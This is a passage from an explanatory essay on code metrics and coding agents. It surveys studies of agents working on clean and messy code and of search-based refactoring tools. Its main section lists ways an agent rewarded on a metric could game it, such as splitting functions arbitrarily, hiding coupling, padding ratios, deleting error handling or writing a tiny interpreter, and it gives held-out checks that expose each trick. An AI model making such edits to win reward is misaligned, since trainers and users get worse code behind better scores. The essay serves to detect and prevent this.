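The studies of human readers may not apply to coding agents. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Mächtle, Serr and colleagues (2026) tested whether classic metrics predict which programs a language model will understand. They gave models a short Python program, an input and a possible output, and asked whether the program would produce that output. They then used about 300 features of the code, inputs and outputs to train a predictor of whether a model would answer correctly.

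Mächtle and colleagues scored the predictor by how often it would rank a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, so guessing would score 50%. It averaged 55% with all the features and 63% with only the most useful ones. A small language model trained on the raw program, input and output reached 86%, so the failures follow patterns that the classic metrics mostly don't capture. They attribute much of the metrics' predictive power to code length, with models doing somewhat worse on longer programs.

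Predicting the output of a short program is very different from changing a repository, where an agent has to find the right code first. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, by Priyansh Trivedi and Olivier Schmitt, tests agents on changing repositories. Both work for SonarSource, which sells the analyzer they used to define clean code.

The two repositories in each of their six pairs behaved the same but had different numbers of rule violations. For three pairs, agents started from clean code and made it worse by copying logic, merging helper functions into the code that called them and adding dead code. For the other three, agents started from messy code and fixed the violations. Anthropic's agent Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then attempted each of the 33 tasks ten times on each version, for 660 trials in total.

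The agent passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the cleaner code and 92.1% on the messier code. Both scores were so high that cleaner code had little room to improve them. But on the cleaner code, the agent read 7.1% fewer tokens, the small units of text that a model processes, and produced 8.5% fewer. It also returned 34% less often to files it had already edited.

Individual tasks varied widely around these averages. Six tasks were designed to be unaffected by cleanliness. Among the others, the agent read fewer tokens on the cleaner version in 16 tasks and more in 11, a split that chance alone could easily produce. Changes in individual tasks ranged from 47% fewer tokens to 44% more.

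The type of task matters most for complexity metrics:

| Type of task | Tasks | Tokens read on cleaner code | Returns to edited files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work in one very complex method or class | 13 | +1.8% | −20% |
| Work across several modules | 14 | −10.7% | −51% |

The agent saved no tokens on the cleaner version when the messier one had its complexity concentrated in one place, which is where a limit on cyclomatic complexity would apply. Trivedi and Schmitt explain that splitting a complex method makes the code easier to follow but spreads its logic over more places, which the agent then has to find.

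Two of their tasks show when splitting up code helps. In one project, a cleanup agent had replaced two methods, each with several hundred lines of cases, with short methods that called about ten named helpers each. The agent doing the task could then search for the right helper by name, and it read 35% fewer tokens. In another project, the cleanup had added helpers around the important logic but left the logic itself unchanged, and the agent doing the task read 8% more tokens.

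The two versions of a repository often had different numbers of comments, which could have distorted the results. Trivedi and Schmitt made the comments more equal in four pairs and repeated the trials. The cleaner code's advantage did not disappear, and in two pairs it grew. In the pair where it grew most, the agent read 18% fewer tokens on the cleaner code, or 13% fewer after adjusting for the length of the files it had read.

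Some of the cleaner versions were only slightly less complex. In the three pairs where agents had cleaned up messy code, cognitive complexity per line fell by only 5% to 9%, while rule violations fell by 72% to 88%. Most of the changes in those repositories affected things other than complexity, such as repeated text, outdated idioms and dead code.

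## Ways to lower each metric without improving the code

The developers in most of the studies above weren't trying to lower a metric. A coding agent rewarded for a low score will tend to learn whatever edits produce one, including edits that leave the code no better or make it worse. The trainer can't simply forbid these edits, because many of them are also refactorings that good programmers use every day. To tell good uses from bad ones, the trainer needs a held-out measure, which is a test or metric that the agent doesn't see and isn't rewarded on.

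### Splitting one function into four

Chapados, Gagné and Dziri (2026), in *Metrics-in-the-Loop*, sent coding agents a complexity report after each change to the code. One report flagged a function called `attrib` with a cyclomatic complexity of 18, which means 17 decision points, against a limit of 6. The easiest way to get a function like that under the limit is to cut it into four pieces, wherever the cuts happen to fall:

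```
def bill(order):                          # 5 decisions, score 6
    ...
    return bill_2(order, total, tax, flags)

def bill_2(order, total, tax, flags):     # 4 decisions, score 5
    ...
    return bill_3(order, total, tax, flags)
```

With four decisions each in `bill_3` and `bill_4` as well, the numbers change like this:

| | One function | Four functions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 18 | 6 |
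| Average score | 18 | 5.25 |
| Sum of scores | 18 | 21 |
| Decision points | 17 | 17 |
| Sum of scores − number of functions + 1 | 18 | 18 |

The split removes no branches. The sum rises by 3 because each new function adds its own "plus one", and Watson and McCabe's formula in the last row cancels this increase. The formula gives the number of tests needed to exercise every decision in the whole program independently, so the split doesn't reduce the testing required.

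A careful programmer might split the same function into `check_address`, `price_items`, `apply_discount` and `add_shipping`. Every number in the table could be the same, but someone could test the discount rules without an address, or change the shipping rates without reading the rest. Watson and McCabe ask whether each new function does a single coherent job. In their example, they moved the search for a maximum out of a word-printing function into a new function, `getmax`, and removed a redundant condition, which lowered the highest score from 11 to 7. They add that the split would not have been justified if the new function had needed access to the old one's local variables and the only name anyone could think of had been "more_printwords".

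Chapados and colleagues check for splitting by recalculating the scores as if every function with only one caller were written inside that caller. This brings both `bill` and the careful version back to 18, so the check detects splitting but doesn't distinguish bad splitting from good. An agent could also defeat it by calling each helper from a second place. The number of variables passed between the pieces is more informative, since `bill_2` needs four and a self-contained helper usually needs one or two. An even better test is to give someone a later change to make, as Patel and colleagues did, and compare how it goes on each version.

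### Moving branches out of the control flow

Cyclomatic complexity covers only control flow and ignores data flow, as *Benefits of Applying Software Design Patterns to Backend Rust Applications* (2026) notes. An agent can therefore lower it by expressing a choice as data. Here a lookup table replaces a chain of `if` statements:

```
VAT = {"DE": 19, "FR": 20, "IT": 22}
rate = VAT[country]
```

This is better code. Someone can check the rates at a glance and add a country without touching any logic. But the same trick also works on choices that don't suit it:

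```
average = {True: total / count, False: 0}[count > 0]
```

Python calculates both entries before it picks one, so this line crashes when `count` is 0, the one case the original `if` handled. A table also doubles in size with each yes-or-no condition added. `RULES[large, member, late](order)` has a complexity of 1 but needs eight entries, and ten conditions would need 1,024. Counting the entries and requiring a hidden test for each shows how much logic has moved into the table.

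Operators offer a smaller saving. Watson and McCabe count `and` as a decision in languages where the second condition runs only if the first is true. An operator that always evaluates both sides adds nothing to the score, which rewards this change:

```
if user is not None and user.active:      # adds 2
if (user is not None) & user.active:      # adds 1
```

The second version crashes if there is no user. Hidden tests with missing and boundary values catch this. Replacing a branch with arithmetic can improve the code when the operation has a familiar name. For example, most readers would prefer `min(x, limit)` to an equivalent `if`.

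With dynamic dispatch, the running program picks a method according to the object's class. The call `shape.draw()` contains no decision point, although it may run the `draw` method of a line, a polygon or an ellipse. Watson and McCabe note that one could represent the call as a case statement with a branch for each possible method, but they decided against counting it that way because a function's score would then depend on classes elsewhere in the program. They account for the hidden choice in later testing instead. If three functions each call `draw` and each call could receive any of the three shapes, a cautious tester checks all nine combinations, while one who trusts the design can check only three.

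Dispatch helps when the same chain of `if` statements about shapes appears in several functions, because a developer can then add a shape by writing one new class instead of editing every chain. If the chain appears only once, dispatch mostly scatters a few lines over several classes. Counting how many methods each call can reach reveals the branches that dispatch hides.

Regular expressions can pack even more into one line:

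```
re.fullmatch(r"(GET|PUT|POST) /\S*( HTTP/1\.[01])?", line)
```

The pattern contains a three-way choice, a loop, an optional part and another choice, but its measured complexity is only 1. It is still easier to check than twenty lines of hand-written parsing, though a pattern ten times as long probably wouldn't be. Running the old and new versions on the same random input, both valid and malformed, and comparing the results will catch many mistakes in the translation.

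The crudest way to remove a branch is to delete something the program needs:

```
try:
    send(payment)
except Timeout:
    queue(payment)
```

Removing the `try`/`except` around `send(payment)` lowers the score by one point in any tool that counts `except`. Few test suites simulate a timeout, but a hidden test that makes the network fail would expose the removal. The damage can go beyond the lost payment, since Patel's study linked changes in error handling to failed follow-on tasks.

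Sometimes the branch is useless and can be removed safely. In an example from Watson and McCabe, a word-printing function checked that a counter was above zero immediately after another check had guaranteed it, so the second check was unnecessary. They also note that no algorithm can determine, for every program, how many of its independent paths can run. A tool can therefore prove that some deletions are safe, but it can't determine whether every deletion is.

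### Why the minimum score is the same for every task

An agent can also move conditions into a configuration file, which most code analyzers never open. That makes sense for shipping rates that an office manager updates every month. But if the entries in the file can set values and jump to one another, the file has become a program, and the code that reads it is an interpreter. A very small one is enough:

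```
def run(m):
    p = 0
    while p >= 0:
        a, b, c = m[p:p + 3]
        m[b] -= m[a]
        p = c if m[b] <= 0 else p + 3
    return m
```

The list `m` holds both instructions and data. Each instruction is three numbers, `a`, `b` and `c`. The interpreter subtracts cell `a` from cell `b`, then jumps to position `c` if the result is zero or negative, and otherwise goes on to the next instruction. Jumping to a negative position stops the program. For example, `run([6, 7, 3, 6, 6, -1, 5, 12])` subtracts 5 from 12, leaves 7 in the last cell and stops.

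The function has one loop and one conditional expression, so its complexity is 3. This single instruction is known to be enough for any computation, given unlimited memory or, as in Python, integers of unlimited size. For any task whose output a computer can calculate from its input, some list of numbers makes `run` perform it. The only other code required is a fixed wrapper with no branches, which puts the input into the list and reads out the answer. So every such task, from adding two numbers to calculating a country's income tax, has an implementation in which no function scores above 3 and the total is 4 (3 for `run` and 1 for the wrapper).

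A trainer therefore can't estimate how much complexity a task requires by pushing the score as low as possible, or treat a score of 3 as evidence that the agent found a simple solution.

Software companies already sell tools that use this construction to protect programs from reverse engineering. *VirtSC* (2019) explains that such a tool translates a program's instructions into a new, random instruction set and adds an interpreter for it. *XuanJia* (2026) calls the technique widely adopted in industry and describes how the original function's body is replaced with a short stub that enters the interpreter. According to *Endogenous Interpretation* (2026), the "program becomes read-only data of a new level".

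*Translingual Obfuscation* (2016) measured how obfuscation affects cyclomatic complexity. It applied Code Virtualizer, a commercial product that makes code harder to understand, to 30% of the functions in each of six open-source C programs. The measured complexity of the compiled programs fell by about 40% on average. In the compression program bzip2, it fell from 1,856 to 1,044. The paper attributes the drop to the analyzer's inability to read the new instructions and warns against taking it as a real simplification. The paper's own tool, which has the same purpose, translates code into Prolog, a very different language, and then compiles it. That raised measured complexity to 2.4 times the original.

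Size is harder to lower this way. The logic removed from the functions has to go into the list, and the list and interpreter together form an ordinary program. The list can therefore be shorter than the shortest ordinary program for the task by at most the length of the interpreter and wrapper. Counting the characters in code and data files together captures the moved logic, but counting lines may not, since a single line can hold a list of any length.

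An agent won't necessarily write its own interpreter to lower its score by a few points. Programming with one instruction is tedious, and in Python, passing a string to `exec` does the same job with much less work. Interpreters are also often good design. Database queries and spreadsheet formulas are programs stored as data, and people use them because the notation suits the problem and one interpreter can run thousands of programs.

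### Merging classes and hiding the links between them

The simplest way to lower CBO is to have fewer classes. The bank program from earlier had five. An agent could merge them all:

```
class Account:
    kind = "plain"
    balance = 0
    def write(self, text):
        print(text)
    def deposit(self, x):
        self.balance += x
        self.write("in")
    def add_interest(self, rate):
        self.deposit(self.balance * rate)
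    def withdraw(self, x):
        if self.kind == "student" and x > 50:
            return
        if self.kind in ("checking", "student") and x > self.balance + 100:
            return
        self.balance -= x
        self.write("out")
```

The highest CBO falls from 3 to 0 and the highest DIT from 2 to 0, but the highest RFC rises from 3 to 4 and the highest cyclomatic complexity from 2 to 5. Measuring class size and cohesion would also reveal the merger. In a program this small, some programmers would prefer the merged version because all the withdrawal rules are in one place, but hardly any would if there were thirty kinds of account. Merging is usually right when one class only passes calls to another, or when developers always have to change the two together.

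Other edits keep the classes apart and hide the links. Each of these lines could replace `self.log.write("in")` in the original program:

```
getattr(import_module("bank_log"), "Log")().write("in")   # reflection
STATE["log"].append("in")                                 # global state
bus.post({"type": "log", "text": "in"})                   # event bus
```

Reflection looks up a class or method by name while the program runs. The second line adds to a shared list that other code prints later. The third line uses an event bus, which passes a message to the methods registered for it. The message is an untyped payload, a plain dictionary instead of an object of a declared class. `Account` depends on logging code as much as before, but a tool that looks for references to the class `Log` finds none. If someone renames `text` to `message` in the code that receives the event, no type checker will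 report that the third line is now wrong.

| Edit | When it improves the code | What exposes it otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection | The program loads plug-ins that did not exist when its authors wrote it | A record of which classes call which while the tests run |
| Global state | All parts of the program read the same settings and none changes them | Hidden tests that run in random order |
| Untyped payload | Data comes from outside in formats the program does not control | The share of values whose type a checker cannot determine |
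| Event bus | Senders have no reason to know who receives a message | A record of calls during the tests |

Such a record covers only the code that the tests run, so an agent with weak tests could still hide links in the rest.

Replacing direct calls with an event bus can lower both CBO and RFC, and many programmers regard it as a good way to reduce coupling. Calling one method on each of four services adds 4 to a class's CBO and 4 to its RFC. Posting an event instead adds 2 to its CBO, for the bus and the event class, and only 1 to its RFC, though the same four services still respond. *Class EventBus*, the documentation for a bus in Guava, Google's library of Java utilities, now recommends against using it. This is partly because the bus makes the connections between senders and receivers harder to find, which can complicate debugging. The bus also doesn't pass a receiver's errors back,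 so the application can't react to them.

Guava's documentation defends the design elsewhere by noting that every receiving method must declare the type of event it accepts, so a search for the event class finds all of its receivers. That is a fair defense for typed events, but it doesn't cover events passed as dictionaries. An agent penalized for CBO has a reason to use dictionaries, because leaving out the event class lowers CBO by another point.

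RFC follows calls only one step, so a class that calls ten methods can lower its RFC by calling a single new method in another class, `do_all`, which calls the ten. This is a sensible simplification if many classes need the same ten steps in the same order. If only one class does, the reader has one more method to open, and a count that includes indirect calls will be slightly higher than before.

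### Flattening a hierarchy by copying code

An agent can bring DIT down to zero by copying inherited code into each subclass:

```
class Checking:
    log = Log()
    balance = 0
    def deposit(self, x):
        self.balance += x
        self.log.write("in")
    def withdraw(self, x):
        if x <= self.balance + 100:
            self.balance -= x
            self.log.write("out")
```

If the agent treats `Savings` and `StudentChecking` the same way, the program ends up with four copies of `deposit`, and the CBO of `Log` rises from 1 to 4. Measuring code size or running a duplicate-code detector reveals the copies. If the analyzer reads only the project's own files, moving the top of the hierarchy into a separate library is even easier.

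People who want to make Java programs hard to understand remove inheritance. *A novel obfuscation* presents a tool that removes as much inheritance as possible from a program to hide its design, and reports that this hinders analysis by humans and software. *Pushing Java Type Obfuscation to the Limit* (Foket, De Sutter and De Bosschere, 2014) combines this step with two others that remove type information, and *Effective and efficient Java‐type obfuscation* uses five such transformations. The methods in the last two papers resemble the untyped payload above because they also remove clues about which kind of object goes where.

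That makes it hard to defend a reward that always favors a lower DIT, but it doesn't show that flat code is bad. Obfuscators work on compiled programs, whose readers have no documentation and often no meaningful names, whereas several groups of students in the inheritance experiments did better with flat source code. Flattening is reasonable when a superclass has only one subclass, or when a subclass uses almost nothing it inherits. In the second case, the usual remedy is composition, which avoids copying any code.

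### Padding a ratio

When a metric is a ratio, an agent can also improve the score by raising the denominator. An agent that adds 60 lines of pointless assignments to a 60-line function with a complexity of 9 cuts its complexity per 100 lines from 15 to 7.5. Averages per function are just as easy to lower. If a program has one function with a complexity of 18, an agent can bring the average down to 2 by adding 16 one-line functions that each return a stored value.

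Watson and McCabe describe a developer who reported a "modified" complexity, the ordinary score divided by the number of branches in the module's case statements, so that long lists of simple cases would count for less. He could then lower a module's complexity from 90 to 10 by adding a ten-branch case statement that did nothing.

Some ratios are harder to lower by adding simple functions. Chapados and colleagues use the share of a program's complexity in functions scoring above 10, with each function weighted by its score times the square root of its line count. A 100-line function with a score of 18 has a weight of 18 × 10 = 180, and a four-line function without branches has a weight of 2. If the long function were the whole program, halving the share would take 90 of the short ones. Splitting the long function into pieces that each score 10 or less is much easier and takes the share to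 zero.

Adding lines can also improve code. Breaking a dense expression into four named steps lowers the complexity per line and makes the code easier to read. Total code size and a tool that finds unused code can together distinguish most padding from such improvements. Running an automatic formatter before measuring also helps, because it keeps line breaks alone from improving the score.

### Which variant of Goodhart's law each edit falls under

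The four variants of Goodhart's law describe how a metric stops tracking the goal, so how an edit is classified depends on how it came about as well as what it does.

| Variant | How it arises here |
|---|---|
| Regressional | Eight patches exist, and the trainer picks the one that happens to use a lookup table |
| Extremal | Splitting continues until the pieces have no purpose of their own, or an interpreter replaces the program |
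| Causal | An edit changes the score and bypasses the quality behind it, as with padding, hidden links, copied methods or a deleted error check |
| Adversarial | The agent makes any of these edits because earlier ones earned reward |

Manheim and Garrabrant divide some of the variants of Goodhart's law into subtypes. Splitting fits the subtype they call a change in regime, because it may help readers up to some point and hurt them beyond it. Padding is metric manipulation, which means setting the metric directly and changing nothing else.

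Their account of the cobra effect describes reward-trained agents best. The agent finds and changes another cause of the metric, one that was constant or unobserved when the person in charge chose the metric. For cyclomatic complexity, that cause is the share of a program's logic written as control flow. In ordinary code this share is high and probably doesn't vary much, so the number of branches is a fair guide to the amount of logic. Moving logic into tables, patterns, configuration files or interpreters lowers the share without reducing the amount of logic. For CBO, the cause is the share of dependencies that are explicit in the source code.

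These problems need different remedies. Choosing among fewer patches reduces the regressional problem, and giving no further reward once the score falls below a set floor helps with the extremal one. Neither remedy stops an agent from hiding a dependency that it would otherwise have written openly.

### How the metrics trade off against each other

Most of these edits lower one metric and raise another. The table shows the usual direction for each.

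| Edit | Highest complexity | Decision points | Code size | CBO | RFC | DIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split a method | Falls | Same | Rises | Same | Rises | Same |
| Replace branches with subclasses | Falls | Falls | Rises | Rises | Varies | Rises |
| Merge a hierarchy into one class | Rises | Rises | Varies | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Flatten by copying | Same | Rises | Rises | Varies | Rises | Falls |
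| Hide links behind an event bus | Same | Same | Same | Falls | Falls | Same |
| Delete error handling | Falls | Falls | Falls | Same or falls | Same or falls | Same |

Some pairs of metrics discourage a particular loophole. Measuring code size discourages flattening an inheritance hierarchy by copying code, and limiting the highest class complexity discourages merging classes. CBO and DIT together discourage needless subclasses, and RFC penalizes splitting a method.

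However, adding metrics together only sets how much a drop in one can offset a rise in another. Suppose the penalty is the highest complexity plus w times the sum of the complexities. Splitting the 18-point function into four lowers the first part by 12 and raises the sum by 3, so the penalty changes by −12 + 3w. Splitting therefore lowers the penalty if w is below 4, whether or not the pieces make sense, while joining four sensible functions into one lowers it if w is above 4. Penalizing the number of decision points instead removes the incentive to split or join, since neither changes that number, but the incentive to use tables, patterns and deletions remains just as strong.

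Combining metrics can also penalize good edits. Watson and McCabe define essential complexity as the complexity left after collapsing all the properly nested `if` statements and loops in a function. In one of their examples, returning from the middle of a search loop lowers cyclomatic complexity from 4 to 3 but makes the function less structured, because the loop now has two exits. They think most programmers would still prefer the new version. Chapados and colleagues also advise agents to use early returns, so a penalty on essential complexity would work against that advice.

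In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Systems via Pressure Fields and Temporal Decay*, Rodriguez (2026) expects agents under a complexity penalty to split functions excessively. He recommends using several unrelated metrics, separate detectors for gaming, and regular checks against human judgments of quality. He tested his agents on scheduling meetings, so his advice about code is a prediction, but the last two rows of the table support using separate detectors. An event bus with untyped messages raises none of the six metrics, and only a record of the running program will reveal the links it hides. Deleting error handling doesn't raise any of them either, and an empty program would have the best possible score on all six. Of the checks discussed here, only a hidden test for the missing behavior would penalize the deletion.

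## What automated refactoring tools did with these metrics

Researchers built programs to optimize code metrics long before coding agents existed. A search-based refactoring tool starts with a working program and makes a small edit that should leave its behavior unchanged, such as moving a method from a class to its superclass. It then recalculates a score built from metrics, keeps the edit if the score improved, undoes it if not, and tries another. This is hill climbing, a simple search method. Other tools use genetic algorithms, which keep many candidate versions of the program at once and combine the best of them.

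In 2004, Mark Harman and John Clark proposed using software metrics as fitness functions, the scores that a search is designed to raise. They also suggested running searches to learn about the metrics. Harman, Clark and Ó Cinnéide (2013) wrote that this had revealed "startling conflicts" between metrics that were supposed to measure the same attribute.

These tools have far less freedom than a coding agent. By 2012, Code-Imp, which several of the studies below used, could make 14 kinds of edit, all of them to classes, fields and the placement of methods. It couldn't split a method, delete error handling or hide a call behind an event bus. Any gaming of the metrics therefore had to come from ordinary refactorings, chosen by an algorithm that had no information about the code's purpose.

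### A reusability score that favored empty classes

In *Search-based refactoring for software maintenance*, O'Keeffe and Ó Cinnéide (2008) used Code-Imp to make Java programs conform to QMOOD, the Quality Model for Object-Oriented Design, which Jagdish Bansiya and Carl Davis published in 2002. QMOOD estimates qualities such as reusability, flexibility and understandability as weighted sums of simpler metrics.

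According to Mohan and Greer's (2018) survey of 50 papers on search-based refactoring, O'Keeffe and Ó Cinnéide found in 2006 that optimizing reusability introduced many featureless classes. In 2008 they used larger test cases and more kinds of edit, and again found the reusability score unsuitable. Flexibility and understandability worked better as objectives.

The formula makes the empty classes easy to explain. Oueslati, Lamothe and Khomh (2025), in *RefAgent*, give it as

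reusability = 0.5 × classes + 0.5 × interface size − 0.25 × coupling + 0.25 × cohesion

The first term is the number of classes in the program. The other three are normally averages over classes, and interface size is measured by the number of public methods. If the tool divides each metric by its value in the original program, the metrics and the score all start at 1.

Now suppose the search adds empty classes until the program has c times as many classes as before. The first term becomes 0.5c. If an empty class counts as zero for interface size, coupling and cohesion, those averages all fall to 1/c, and the score is

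0.5c + 0.5/c − 0.25/c + 0.25/c = 0.5 × (c + 1/c)

The score rises from 1 to 1.25 when the number of classes doubles, and to 5.05 when there are ten times as many. The score has no upper limit. The first few empty classes add almost nothing, because the lower average interface size nearly cancels their benefit, but a hill climber accepts any gain.

QMOOD's understandability formula subtracts 0.33 times the number of classes, so a search can't raise the score indefinitely by adding classes. The two formulas belong to the same quality model but give the number of classes weights of opposite sign.

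### Five cohesion metrics under the same edits

In *Experimental Assessment of Software Metrics Using Automated Refactoring* (2012), Ó Cinnéide, Tratt and colleagues used a search to study metrics, as Harman and Clark had proposed. They chose five measures of cohesion, all based on which methods of a class use which of its fields. The refactoring tool Code-Imp refactored eight Java programs totaling about 300,000 lines, keeping any edit that improved at least one of the five metrics.

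The search made 3,453 edits. Five metrics form ten pairs, so this gave 34,530 comparisons:

| What the two metrics did | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|
| Both improved, both worsened or both stayed the same | 45% |
| One changed and the other stayed the same | 17% |
| One improved and the other worsened | 38% |

The 38% figure probably overstates how often the metrics conflict over edits in general. Most random edits make cohesion worse by every measure, and the search discarded those. The figure is still relevant to an optimizer, which would discard them too.

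Some metrics also conflicted more than others. Changes in three of them, LSCC, TCC and SCOM, had rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.70 with each other, while changes in a fourth, CC, had correlations of only −0.28 to 0.10 with those three. A search can still look for edits that improve one metric without worsening the others, though it will have fewer edits to choose from. Ó Cinnéide and colleagues' conclusion that improving a system with a combination of conflicting metrics is impossible is therefore too strong.

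Coupling metrics conflict less often. Mohan and Greer describe a 2013 study by Varsha Veerappa and Rachel Harrison that used Code-Imp to compare four coupling metrics. The metrics directly conflicted in about 7% of comparisons, but in 55% one metric changed while the other did not. An optimizer that uses a single coupling metric may therefore miss many changes that would affect another.

### A bad edit with a perfect score

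In a second experiment, Ó Cinnéide and colleagues tightened the rule so that the search could keep an edit only if it improved the chosen metric for at least one class and worsened it for none. With LSCC as the objective, the search still made what they considered a harmful series of edits to the graphics program JHotDraw.

For a class with l fields and k methods, where k is at least 2,

LSCC = (sum of x × (x − 1) over all fields) / (l × k × (k − 1))

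where x is the number of methods that use a field. Suppose a checking account class has two methods, `deposit` and `withdraw`, and two fields. Both methods use `balance`, but only `withdraw` uses `overdraft_limit`. The LSCC is (2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / (2 × 2 × 1) = 0.5.

Moving `overdraft_limit` to the superclass leaves one field that both methods use, so the score rises to 2 / (1 × 2 × 1) = 1, the maximum. If the superclass has several methods but no fields, its LSCC is 0 and stays at 0 because none of its methods use the new field. The edit passes the strict rule, but every other kind of account now inherits an overdraft limit it doesn't need.

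Small changes in a metric's definition also mattered. When the search optimized LSCC on JHotDraw, TCC mostly rose too, with a rank correlation of 0.8 over 33 edits. Ó Cinnéide and colleagues then used versions of both metrics that include inherited methods and fields. When the search optimized that version of TCC, the correlation between the two metrics was −0.8 over 91 edits.

### Whether better scores meant better code

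Most of this research measured success with the same metrics that the search was optimizing, so it can't show whether those metrics are valid targets. Mohan and Greer describe two studies that looked beyond the metrics being optimized.

In 2011, Ó Cinnéide and two colleagues introduced cohesion problems into a small Java program and had Code-Imp repair it using LSCC. Ten volunteers with industrial experience wrote tests for the program before and after the repair and reported little difference in difficulty. The researchers suspected the program was too small for its structure to matter, and some volunteers said their programming tools had made the original problems easy to handle. The test was weak, but a trainer would want this kind of test before rewarding an agent for improving a metric.

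The other study, from 2012, optimized four security metrics on a Java application. The metrics improved by 27% on average, but closer analysis showed that only part of this was a real improvement in security and the rest came from flaws in the metrics. This happened even though the search accepted only edits that worsened none of the four metrics.

### How far developers are from the optimum

Some search tools work on a larger scale and reorganize a program's classes into modules. They usually try to maximize cohesion within modules and minimize coupling between them. Oliveto (2016), in *Using cohesion and coupling for software remodularization*, objected that these tools assume, without empirical support, that developers want an optimal balance of the two. The study examined 100 open-source systems and surveyed 29 developers about what guides their decisions.

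Paixao, Harman and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Cohesion and Coupling*, compared developers' designs with those an optimizer could find. Across 233 releases of ten systems, the developers' module structures scored significantly better than arbitrary ones, so the metrics reflect something developers try to achieve. An optimizer could still improve cohesion and coupling by 25% on average, but only by changing more than 57% of the structure.

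That gap has two possible explanations. Developers may want the better structure but find the reorganization too disruptive, since everyone would have to relearn where things are. Or they may group classes for reasons that dependencies don't record, such as which team is responsible for them. The release histories show that developers tend to avoid large disruptions, which supports the first explanation but doesn't rule out the second.

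### Searches that limit disruption

The results so far give little reason to maximize a single score. Many later tools instead search for good compromises between several objectives. One version of a program dominates another if it is better on at least one objective and no worse on the rest. The search returns the versions that no other version dominates, called the Pareto front, and a developer chooses among them.

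Mark Harman and Laurence Tratt introduced Pareto optimality to refactoring in 2007. One of their examples paired coupling between objects (CBO) with the standard deviation of the number of methods per class. The pairing is sensible because moving methods into one huge class can lower CBO but makes class sizes more uneven. A Pareto front shows developers the trade-off between the two metrics without requiring anyone to choose weights in advance.

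Pareto optimization doesn't correct a bad objective, however. Mkaouer, Kessentini and colleagues treated QMOOD's qualities as separate objectives. If reusability is one of them, a version with many empty classes can stay on the Pareto front simply because no other version scores higher on reusability. A person can reject that version, but a training procedure that rewards every version on the front will reward it too.

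An objective that counts changes is more useful against this kind of excess. *Multi-criteria Code Refactoring using Search-Based Software Engineering* (Ouni, Kessentini and colleagues, 2015) included the number of code changes and the preservation of the design's meaning among its criteria. Paixao and colleagues searched for module structures that improved cohesion with as little disruption as possible. They improved the cohesion of developers' designs by 22.52% without exceeding the disruption developers already tolerated. This suggests that much of the available improvement doesn't require rebuilding most of the system.

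The best evidence that developers find such suggestions useful comes from the payment company Adyen. Schröder, van der Feltz and colleagues (2021), in *Search-Based Software Re-Modularization*, applied a genetic algorithm to its code, which had more than 5.5 million lines in hundreds of modules. The algorithm proposed moving classes between existing modules, with four objectives:

- few dependencies between modules
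- many dependencies within each module, relative to the number possible
- few moved classes
- a low cost of rebuilding the software after changes.

The last objective is unusually close to something Adyen wants for its own sake, which is to spend less time on builds. When a developer changes a module, Adyen has to recompile it and every module that depends on it, directly or indirectly. A build took almost an hour, too long to repeat for every candidate, so the algorithm estimated each module's build time from its number of lines and multiplied it by how often changes would force a rebuild.

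Adyen's developers saw value in the suggestions, which also improved the metrics. The algorithm often correctly identified classes that were in the wrong module, but it was often imprecise about where they should go, possibly because each of Adyen's modules has its own business responsibility. Dependencies can show that a class has little to do with its neighbors, but not which part of the business it serves. The output was useful as a list of classes for developers to review, but applying every suggestion automatically would have moved some classes from one wrong module to another.

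### Language-model agents on the same quality model

Oueslati and colleagues compared RefAgent with RefGen, a search-based tool that looks for a sequence of edits that removes known design problems. RefAgent is a group of language-model agents that refactors Java projects one class at a time. One agent reads the code and its metrics and writes a plan. Another rewrites the class, and two more compile and test it, sending back errors for up to 20 rounds each.

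The table shows the average change in QMOOD scores for eight Apache projects, with OpenAI's GPT-4o as RefAgent's model.

| Quality | RefAgent | RefGen |
|---|---|---|
| Reusability | +8.2% | +16.5% |
| Flexibility | −0.6% | −5.9% |
| Understandability | −14.3% | −19.7% |
| Functionality | +4.8% | 0% |
| Extendibility | 0% | +5.9% |
| Effectiveness | +4.3% | −9.7% |

In Oueslati and colleagues' table, RefGen's gain in reusability is twice as large as RefAgent's, although they write that RefAgent improved reusability compared to RefGen. Both tools lowered understandability. They attribute RefAgent's drop to its success in reducing complexity, which they say can make code less understandable. But QMOOD measures complexity by the number of methods and subtracts it from understandability, so reducing complexity would raise the understandability score.

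A likelier cause is Extract Method, one of RefAgent's most common edits, which moves part of a long method into a new one. Each new method lowers the understandability score, even if it makes the code easier to read. If the new method is public, it also increases interface size, which raises the reusability score. Having more methods may therefore explain both the gain in reusability and the loss in understandability. The paper's printed formula for understandability also lists four terms twice, including the number of methods, which would distort the results if the calculation also counted them twice.

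The comparison was also uneven because RefGen ran in a simulation mode that applies edits to a model of the design, so its edits never had to compile or pass a test. RefAgent changed real code and achieved a median test pass rate of 90%, compared with 44.5% for a single agent with one attempt. RefAgent's language models date from 2024. Current ones would probably break fewer tests, but they would still lose understandability points for every method they extracted.

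## Coding agents that see a metric while they work

RefAgent's planner read a class's metrics before proposing edits. In newer experiments, a coding agent gets new measurements after each change, as a developer would from a code analyzer. This optimizes for the metric less strongly than training does. The model's weights stay the same, so a trick that lowers the score in one run does not become more likely in the next. The agent can also read what the metric is for and decide to leave a flagged function alone. If agents game a metric under these conditions, models trained on it probably will too, but the absence of gaming here is only weak evidence that training would be safe from it.

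Feedback of this kind is the best-measured use of the classic metrics with coding agents so far.

### How agents' code degrades without feedback

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark in which agents have to build on their own earlier design decisions. It has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives a new specification and the code it has written so far, but not the earlier conversation or the tests. One problem starts with a command-line tool that searches Python files. Later checkpoints add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, then three more languages. An agent that scatters Python-specific logic through the program at the start has to rewrite much of it later.

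SlopCodeBench is also the source of the erosion index, which came up earlier as the share of a program's complexity in functions scoring above 10. Each function has a mass,

mass = V(G) × √lines

and the index is

erosion = (mass of functions with V(G) above 10) / (mass of all functions)

Suppose a program has one 64-line function with a complexity of 15 and ten 9-line functions with a complexity of 4. The large function has a mass of 15 × 8 = 120. The small ones have a mass of 4 × 3 = 12 each, or 120 together, so erosion is 0.5.

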